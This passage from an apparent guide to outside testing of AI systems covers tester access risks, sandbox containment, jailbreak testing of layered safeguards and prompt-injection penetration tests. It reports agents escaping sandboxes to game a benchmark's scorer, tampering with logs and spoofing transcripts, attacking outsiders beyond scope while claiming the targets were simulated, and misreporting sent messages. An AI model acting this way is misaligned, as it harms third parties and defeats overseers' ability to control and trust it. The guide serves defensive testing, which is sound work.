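The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Hurel and colleagues' framework in May 2026. It describes how outside testers' access could harm a host and what both sides can do about it. The framework draws on three online workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including staff from leading AI developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers must give, though the framework recommends matching protection to the risk instead of simply refusing access.

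Hurel and colleagues name seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains a copy on large numbers of the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone secretly alters the model, for example to weaken its safeguards.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards.
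- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals a tester's password or digital key.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access still works after the test has ended, and someone uses it.

Their matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. A dash means they gave no rating. The table leaves out the matrix's column for "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, which they treat as a possible outcome of the other risks.

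| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
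| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Data and results from evaluations | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections around the model | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that the attack is likely. For instance, the high rating for bypass through questions and answers should not alarm a host that has hired people to attempt such a bypass.

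Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, which seems right, because a tester could leave behind a model that behaves differently for everyone. They rank questions and answers, along with evaluation data, as the least risky, although settings is the only row in their table without a high rating. The table also has a dash for stolen credentials in the row for tools and connections, but another table in the framework lists that risk for the same kind of access. The dash is probably an oversight, and a host should not take it to mean that the risk is absent.

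Hurel and colleagues base the ratings on expert judgement, public incidents and research, and call them indicative. Few of their examples involve outside testers. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how dangerous testers are.

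### Controls on the testers' access

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, for example, the developer can let testers use the weights only inside a sealed environment from which they can't export anything. Both sides review the session logs, and the contract requires the testers to destroy their data afterwards. To end access on time, the developer issues credentials that expire automatically, and both sides work through a checklist when a tester leaves.

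Developers can also give testers some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the weights. Testers use a controlled interface to request, for example, measurements of the model's internal activity, and receive only the results. Charnock and colleagues favour such arrangements but acknowledge that secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that several privacy tools are too inefficient for large models.

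Charnock and colleagues expect companies to be able to manage the security risks, partly because other industries already give auditors temporary accounts and supervised rooms for reading documents. The comparison works well for documents but less well for weights. Leaked financial records would embarrass a company and perhaps cost it money, but someone could use leaked weights to write malware. A host should therefore be much more willing to show a tester a design document than to let the tester download the model.

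These controls also take staff time, because someone has to open accounts, answer questions and investigate odd log entries. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the test. This is probably worth doing even in a small company, since testers may otherwise spend two weeks of a three-week test waiting for access.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for the technical controls for every risk, and never give the testers sole responsibility for anything. This suits a test on the developer's computers in which the danger comes from people. But testers often run a model on their own systems, and the model itself may act in ways nobody intended. Hurel and colleagues mention this danger but mostly leave it out of their framework. Two months after they published it, several test environments failed because models acted in unintended ways.

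### What containment involves

An agent that can run programs needs somewhere to run them without damaging anything else. This is usually a *sandbox*, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Any program the agent starts runs in the sandbox, with limited access to other systems.

The sandbox's network should connect only to the systems that the test requires. The agent's passwords should give access to nothing valuable and expire after the test. A log should record what the agent does, and a person or a monitoring program should watch the agent as it works. Someone also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation.

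A sandbox can also leak information. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A host that wants to keep a test secret should check what the file names, account names and old records in the sandbox reveal.

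### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident of the summer took place during a test inside OpenAI. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents worked on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, each in a separate sandbox. OpenAI had meant them to stay isolated, but they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

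METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR notes that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR did the work without payment and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

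METR concluded that the agents in the break-in were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The first reports had said they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

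OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox but did not cut off every way for the agents to communicate. A host that runs many agents at once should therefore check what they can all reach, including shared storage and public websites, because agents may exchange messages anywhere one can write and another can read.

The logs were not fully reliable either. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators normally rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did, so a host should keep a separate record of network traffic and commands on a machine the agent cannot reach.

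### What failed at the outside testers

Later that month, AISI's agents attacked outsiders through the internet access they had been given, without breaking out of their sandbox. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff could stop the agents quickly after the alert, but they needed to stop them when the behaviour began.

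Outsiders prevented some of the harm. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being alert.

Separate runs influenced one another here too. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Cleaning the sandbox between runs would not have removed the messages, accounts or token, because they were on someone else's website.

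AISI also found mistakes in the task. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not finish without going out of scope. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but that cannot fully explain it, because agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed. It is still worth having someone complete the task by the intended route before any agent tries it.

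The mistake in Irregular's test was simpler. The test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and began repairs. It later reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. One error in a shared environment can affect several hosts, so a host should ask an outside testing firm who else uses the firm's systems and who checks them.

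The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Why instructions are not enough

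The letting-agent company's rules require the testers to include their own limits in an automated attacker's instructions. Later research on the AISI incident suggests why a host should not rely on those instructions.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation, where the model could do no harm. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

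Järviniemi and colleagues do not excuse the model for correctly guessing that the people in these experiments were simulated, because its reasons were bad and it had given the same kind of reasons in July, when the people were real. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A supervisor who reads "this is only a test" in an agent's reasoning might let the agent continue.

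In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### AISI's new environment

After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and reviewed past ones for similar behaviour. It announced on 1 October that it was resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the changes.

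AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, and staff now have to justify giving an agent any access. It monitors tests as they run, using a system that is meant to flag or block actions outside the scope. It has also reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

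Stricter containment makes a test less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. A host can recover some realism by putting the necessary tools inside the sandbox or allowing downloads from a short list of sites. This takes more work than allowing full internet access, and the testers will still miss any attack that depends on a site not on the list. For most hosts this gap is acceptable, and the test report can mention it.

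The letting-agent company can apply these lessons without a government budget. It would give the testers a separate copy of the assistant, with a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. Saved pages, including the one the fraudster controls, would replace the live web. Passwords would open only the test accounts and expire on the last day of week six. The logs would go to a machine that neither the assistant nor the automated attacker can reach.

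The plan to run that attacker overnight needs more thought, because nobody will be watching. The company could pay someone to monitor it, or set a rule that cuts the network connection and cancels the passwords as soon as the attacker tries an address outside the list. The prompt-injection specialist should test that rule by triggering it on the first afternoon, while the engineers are still in the office.

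## Testing a model's safeguards against misuse

The letting-agent company's brief leaves the model's safeguards against misuse to the developer, so the developer has to commission its own test of them. The testers might try to refute the claim "A stranger with an ordinary account and a week to spare cannot get our model to guide them through breaking into a company's network."

Such a test usually runs as a loop. The host and the testers list the safeguards and agree on what the model must refuse and how to score its answers. The testers then attack the safeguards individually and together and report which attacks worked. The host fixes the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. Most of the public detail about these tests comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI. AISI's red team spends much of its time looking for universal jailbreaks.

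### Mapping the layers

A large developer's safeguards come in layers, and testers who don't know which layer stopped them cannot tell the host much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes six main layers.

| Layer | What it does | What testers can learn by attacking it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines the request | How often the model complies when no filter is watching |
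| Activation classifiers | They watch the model's internal activity as it writes, and pause the answer for a check if it looks harmful | Which harmful answers never cause a pause |
| Topic classifier | It quickly picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking | Which dangerous conversations it fails to pick out |
| Safety reasoner | A slower model compares those conversations with a written policy and blocks forbidden answers | Which forbidden answers it mistakes for permitted ones |
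| Account enforcement | It restricts or bans users whose accounts collect too many warnings | How many attempts an attacker gets |
| Trusted access | It gives vetted researchers and companies more help than the public gets | Whether an impostor could pass the vetting |

Safeguards can differ between models in the same family. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes and put activation classifiers on only the two more capable ones, so a test of the largest model would not show how well the smallest is protected.

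It also helps to record what happens after a layer detects something. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, when the model's classifiers detect a hacking request, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. A tester who gets a forbidden answer from Fable 5 therefore has to find out which model wrote it, since hacking advice from the weaker model is less of a worry.

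### The forbidden tasks and the scoring guide

In the earlier example of a library that forbids its chatbot to reveal the endings of detective novels, the library and its testers might choose 40 novels. The testers develop an attack on ten of them and then try it, unchanged, on the other 30. An attack that works on 25 of those 30 is close to universal, and is a much bigger problem for the library than an attack that works on only one.

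The scoring guide defines in advance what counts as success. Naming the right murderer might earn two points, and narrowing the field to two suspects might earn one. If the chatbot confidently accuses the wrong person, the answer earns no points because it reveals nothing.

OpenAI tests universal jailbreaks in two stages. A jailbreak first has to produce forbidden answers to several test requests. OpenAI then tries the jailbreaks that succeed on long hacking tasks that take the model up to hundreds of steps. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single task, because a serious cyberattack needs so many exchanges with the model that an attacker who had to find a new jailbreak for each would soon give up. The long tasks also show whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable, which would make the jailbreak less useful to an attacker.

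The guide should also include permitted requests, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the product unusable. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested both kinds of request for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the additional refused requests were. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers the model gave instead of refusing varied a lot in risk.

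There is no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has published an early draft of one, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system. Until one of these is widely adopted, the host and the testers have to write their own definitions of severity before the test, when neither side yet knows which definition would favor it.

### One layer at a time, then all together

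Testing a layer alone shows what it contributes. In its biological tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that persistent experts could get the model itself to give forbidden answers, but that the safety reasoner identified the serious jailbreaks. A test of the whole system would have shown only that the answers were blocked, not that blocking those attacks depended on a single layer.

Testing each safeguard separately does not show how well they work together. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of dangerous requests and a filter also misses 5%. If the misses were unrelated, only one dangerous request in 400 would get past both. But attackers look for exactly those requests, and the misses may well be related, since two layers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same things. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. Testers still need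 to attack the assembled system to find out whether that is enough.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 illustrates both kinds of test. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI then measured the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6% |
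| Jailbreak, with the filters not blocking anything | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the safeguards as they stood in the first round | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so the reduction in damage came from the filters. The last row applies only to this jailbreak. AISI tested the same safeguards and found other universal jailbreaks in every round.

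### Repairing and testing again

The new round should search for different attacks as well as variations of the old one, because a repair may open a gap somewhere else. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new ones. The known hacking jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place.

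The new test also has to cover the version that customers will use. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from verifying the final set-up. OpenAI reports that this set-up blocked all the verified, serious jailbreaks from its other outside testers. That is useful evidence, but it does not replace a second attempt by the team that broke the safeguards. A host can reduce the risk of an unverified final set-up by checking the testers' version a few days early and reserving some of their time after the last repair.

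### AISI and OpenAI, May to August 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the whole testing loop. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent (released in July) and GPT-5 (released in August). AISI's team included specialists in attacking AI and in biosecurity. The two organisations intended the work to continue and did not tie it to one launch. The paper also covers a separate US test of ChatGPT Agent's product security.

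OpenAI gave AISI much more than a customer would get:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so that testers could find weaknesses faster
- the option of having particular safeguards switched off, including the system that bans accounts

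The teams met about once a week, as needed, and OpenAI's engineers took part directly. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. When a result raised a new question, OpenAI built special configurations for the next round of tests.

AISI wrote up more than a dozen vulnerabilities in detail, and OpenAI sorted them by urgency. OpenAI addressed some with engineering changes to the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by further training its classifiers on their weak points. It also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks, which the testers had found partly by hand and partly with automated tools, and used them to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

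OpenAI describes the tests of the complete product as especially useful. These tests uncovered configuration mistakes that let harmful material through unchecked. Testing the classifiers alone would not have found the mistakes, because the classifiers never received the material.

By the end, AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI concluded that OpenAI's monitoring would probably flag a criminal who tried the same thing, and that the criminal would eventually lose their account.

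This implies that AISI could still find universal jailbreaks. The published wording is also OpenAI's. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the deep access, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. Neither organisation published how long the attacks took at the start and end, which would have shown what "substantially" meant.

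Besides AISI's testing, OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, and used several other outside testers.

### Testers who could not lose their accounts

Switching off the bans made the test more productive. With them on, an AISI expert might have triggered enough warnings to lose the account within hours, and would then have spent hours more getting another one. OpenAI would have learned that its bans work on someone who makes no effort to hide, but little about the filters behind them.

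The number of vulnerabilities AISI found is a poor guide to how many an ordinary criminal would find. OpenAI notes that some of the failures would be much harder to discover without AISI's access and skill. The time an attack took is a poor guide too, because AISI could work for six hours without interruption, while a criminal might have to spread those hours over a series of accounts, any of which may be shut down.

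The point also counts against OpenAI. The most reassuring part of AISI's conclusion is that an attacker would probably get caught, but the testers had switched off the ban system that would catch them. AISI instead predicted this outcome from the number of warnings its work generated, which is a reasonable inference.

A host could test the prediction with little effort by having the ban system record its decisions without carrying them out. The testers can then keep working, and the report can give both times, for instance nine hours to find a jailbreak and 40 minutes until the testers would have lost their first account. The test would leave open how easily a banned attacker could return under another name. It would also leave open what happens when somebody who has found a universal jailbreak shares it, because the people who receive it need far fewer attempts and set off far fewer warnings.

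### The American and British tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process. The US centre and AISI each tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testing began before the models' release and continued afterwards.

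Anthropic gave the testers access similar to what OpenAI gave. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding. They also had versions of the models with no protection, full protection and several levels in between, so they could develop an attack against a weakly protected version and improve it against stronger ones. Anthropic also gave them a list of the weaknesses it already knew about, which saved them the time of rediscovering them. During the busiest periods the teams were in daily contact.

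The testers found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic could fix most of those it describes individually by patching the flaw or improving what the classifiers detect. A more serious weakness emerged when the testers developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection methods did not recognise. Anthropic decided that blocking only this jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

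The library's chatbot gave away the ending when a reader asked for the murderer's letter of apology. If the library blocks letters of apology, another reader could still ask for the murderer's thank-you note to a lawyer. A filter that checks every reply against a list of all the murderers' names would catch both. It would take longer to build, and it would probably also block some innocent conversations about characters who share a name with a murderer.

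Most hosts will be tempted to patch rather than redesign, especially in the week before a launch. A fair rule might be to patch at once and consider a redesign if a second jailbreak works for the same reason as the first. Anthropic did not wait for a second one, which suggests that the testers had explained why the attack worked and not only shown that it did. They probably needed their deep access to explain it.

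The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published its account. It didn't report how many weaknesses the testers found or how long they took to find, so the account is better evidence that the tests led to repairs than of how strong the repaired classifiers were.

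### How long it takes to break the safeguards

AISI mainly measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, calls this a pretty rough metric in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and says the team is working on better ones. News reports tend to leave out that the published figures cover different systems and different kinds of misuse.

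| Published | System | Kind of misuse | Time AISI's experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An unnamed leading system | Biological | 10 minutes, with a weakness already public |
| December 2025 | Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model, tested on two kinds of request | Biological; other harmful requests | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
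| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | A few hours for single answers, then two days to make it sometimes work over several steps; not yet universal |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

The first two rows come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and are the source of the claim that safeguards became about 40 times stronger. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as one "between model generations". This slightly overstates the evidence, because AISI names neither system and the two may come from different companies. Davies reports that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, a tenfold range at a single point in time. Part of the 40-fold increase could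 therefore reflect which companies AISI compared.

The third row is more worrying for a buyer. Davies explains that the same model could resist attacks for hours when the subject was biological weapons but for only ten minutes on other harmful subjects, because companies had invested in protecting a narrow set of topics. A customer who reads that a model withstood seven hours of expert attack should ask which subjects the attack covered.

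The figures in the table are not directly comparable, so they don't show that progress stopped at about seven hours. The 2025 figures that show the increase are for biological misuse, while the 2026 figures are for hacking. If the "other harmful requests" of 2025 included hacking, then protection against hacking has improved a great deal since, but Davies did not list what they were. The attackers also improved. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so six hours in April may reflect stronger safeguards than six hours would have a year earlier. For GPT-5.6, AISI could also read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which no outside attacker could.

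The six-hour figure also appears in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May about AISI getting hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model. This is almost certainly the same GPT-5.5 test. The article also describes AISI's experts getting instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot the newspaper agreed not to name, so at least one system's biological safeguards could still be broken in 2026.

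Davies announced the Fable 5 result on X on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, and described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Three days later the US government restricted the model. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding and said officials had described a potential jailbreak that was narrow, not universal. SiliconANGLE linked the order to AISI's result, though the government had not confirmed the link. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the restrictions did follow a hacking jailbreak, which has since been addressed, and that the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's main product was unavailable for more than two weeks while people disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, including whether it was universal.

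Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, the US centre tested the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but the result can't be added to the table without a time, a method or a list of forbidden tasks.

The best result so far is for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Before the release, four private testing organisations attacked the model with more access than a customer has, and none found a jailbreak that worked broadly enough and left enough of the model's skill intact to meet OpenAI's criteria. For GPT-5.6, four private organisations had reported problems that OpenAI had to fix before launch. The refusal rate on OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks also rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. But in its account of the jailbreak tests,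 OpenAI mentions none by AISI, which had jailbroken the two previous models, and OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks.

### Are safeguards that always break worth having?

A pessimist can point out that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, and that the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as models with no safeguards. At €200 an hour, the seven hours of expert time needed for the whole attack would cost €1,400, which a foreign intelligence service could easily afford. Davies thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem, because attackers have found more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress.

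An optimist would reply that most people who might misuse a model are not experts and do not work for a foreign intelligence service. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff, but it has not published a measurement of this. Its figures also cover only whether the model complied, not whether the information was correct or a novice could have used it. The improvement came from work that any company could do. In a large public contest, models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Resistance depended mainly on how much the company had invested in defences.

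The optimist seems to be right about amateurs and the pessimist about well-funded attackers. For people in between, such as a competent criminal with a few thousand euros, the expert's time costs too little to deter them much, and a lot depends on detection. Account enforcement is therefore more important than its place near the bottom of the table of layers suggests, but the published tests reveal less about it than about any other layer.

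Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot detect misuse, because anyone can run the model privately. Users can also cheaply remove the model's refusals and switch off any filter. The availability of such models limits what good safeguards on a closed model can achieve. AISI argues that these safeguards give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. In July 2026 it found that two recent models with public weights were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even unbreakable safeguards on a closed model would therefore have delayed a determined hacker by about half a year.

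## Penetration testing of AI agents and products

A test of safeguards against misuse can miss prompt injection, because an assistant can harm its user without writing anything forbidden. To find such weaknesses, a host needs a penetration test of the whole product, including the model, the software around it and the accounts the assistant can use.

Penetration testers go through much the same stages whatever they attack. They plan the test, map the system, look for weaknesses, prove that an attacker could use them, work out how far the attacker would get, and clean up afterwards. All these stages apply when the product contains a model, but each involves more work.

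### What a model adds to each stage

An ordinary penetration test plan lists the computers and accounts that the testers may attack. A plan for testing an agent must also name the tools the agent will have during the test, the outside accounts it can reach and the exact model version. Sinha and colleagues advise estimating in advance what each part of the AI system is worth to the organisation and how likely someone is to attack it. For the letting-agent company, the tenants' passport scans are worth far more than the assistant's standing instructions, so a team that spent a week extracting the instructions would have wasted most of it. Since results vary by chance, the plan should also state how many times the testers will repeat each attack.

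In a conventional test, mapping means finding out which computers respond, what software they run and who can log in. An AI model may treat anything it reads as an instruction, so testers of an AI product also list every source of text it reads, who can write to each source, and every action the product can take. The danger lies wherever text that an outsider can write could lead the product to take an action the outsider wants.

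Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm drew such a map for Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. The testers distinguished the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, from Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools moved data between the two.

A map of the letting agents' assistant might start like the one below. In this example, the testers discover in the first week that the assistant keeps notes on each tenancy, which the company forgot to mention in its brief.

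| Part of the product | Who can influence it | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| The letting agent's inbox | Anyone who knows the address | A way to give the assistant instructions |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the page | The same, if the assistant opens the page |
| Notes on each tenancy | The assistant, after reading an email | Instructions that still work next week |
| The tool that sends replies | The assistant | A way to get data out, or to write in the letting agent's name |
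| The letting agent's login | The assistant, which acts with it | Whatever the letting agent can open |

When an AI agent has stored memory, a single mistake can have lasting effects. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes weaknesses in ChatGPT that could let an attacker take data from a user's connected email and file storage. It also shows that an attacker, once in, could keep receiving the user's later conversations. OpenAI patched the vulnerability in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). A team that closes the conversation after each attack would miss this kind of weakness. Testers need to start a new conversation the next day and check whether anything they planted still has an effect.

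United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* points out that an AI browser acts with its user's logins, so other systems treat its actions as the user's own. If the letting agents' assistant sends a tenant the wrong bank details from a connected email account, the mail provider's records will show an ordinary message from the letting agents. The testers therefore need the assistant's own logs to tell its actions from the user's.

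Penetration testers of AI products still need to look for the weaknesses found in ordinary software, such as outdated components, badly set permissions and pages with too few checks on visitors. They also plant instructions in each kind of text the model reads and see which ones it follows. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unrepairable weakness such as prompt injection as a class, with each working attack as a separate finding within it, so that blocking one attack does not mark the whole class as resolved.

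Proving a weakness takes longer because one demonstration is not enough. In the Comet test, one attack text contained a few accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Testers who had spelled everything correctly might have concluded that the assistant could resist that attack. Varying the wording, the user's request and the other material in the mailbox is therefore worthwhile, as is saving the exact text and model version each time.

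Testers should also check that an attack's effect really occurred. An assistant may say it has forwarded a passport scan when it has sent nothing, or it may send one without mentioning it. The mail server's records will show whether the scan was sent.

Once testers have broken in, they look for what an intruder could reach next. With an AI agent, this depends mostly on its permissions. If a planted email can make the assistant send one attachment, testers check whether it can also make the assistant send every attachment in the mailbox or write to other agencies, and whether the letting agent would notice. Requiring a person to approve each message may stop the attack, but testers should try this on someone doing the job at normal speed, because a person who has already approved 80 routine replies that day may not read the next one.

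After testing an agent, the team has to remove its own accounts, files and programs, as it would after a conventional test. It also has to delete the planted emails and pages, clear the assistant's memory, cancel any tasks the assistant has scheduled and disconnect the test accounts. An instruction left in a tenancy note could trigger the attack months later, this time involving a real tenant's passport. If the company trains models on its users' conversations, it should exclude the test conversations or at least label them.

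### The July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent

The best public example of such a test is the July 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, the US testing centre. The OpenAI product browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team combined expertise in computer security and AI agent security. OpenAI gave the team early access, which helped it understand how the system fitted together before it attacked the released product.

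The team found two previously unknown flaws of a kind found in ordinary software. At first it thought attackers couldn't exploit either one, because other protections in the product's design blocked them. After further analysis, the team got past those protections by combining the two flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, making it act for the attacker instead of its user. This exploit chain also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time.

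Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could access during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own flaws.

A team that tested only the model would have found, at most, that someone could hijack the agent. It would have missed the two software flaws and therefore the route to the user's other accounts. If the team had tested only the software, it might have found both flaws but would probably have concluded, as CAISI first did, that they were harmless. If OpenAI had commissioned both tests separately, it might have received two reports of minor problems and sent them to different engineers.

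CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless. This is probably a mistake, since the article is retelling OpenAI's account, which attributes that judgement to CAISI. The difference changes the lesson somewhat. A company that dismisses flaws in its own product may be complacent, but in OpenAI's account the attackers nearly discarded the flaws even though they wanted them to matter.

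Almost everything public about the test comes from OpenAI. NIST confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements. OpenAI has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, though it may have described it as gently as it could. OpenAI did not publish how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, how long the team worked or whether CAISI attacked the repaired version.

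OpenAI also did not explain which part of the exploit chain it fixed. The speed of the fix suggests that engineers repaired one or both of the conventional flaws, since prompt injection has no complete fix. Fixing one flaw is enough to stop the chain, but if the agent remained open to hijacking, an attacker would need only a new software flaw to build another.

### Why a product can fail when its parts pass

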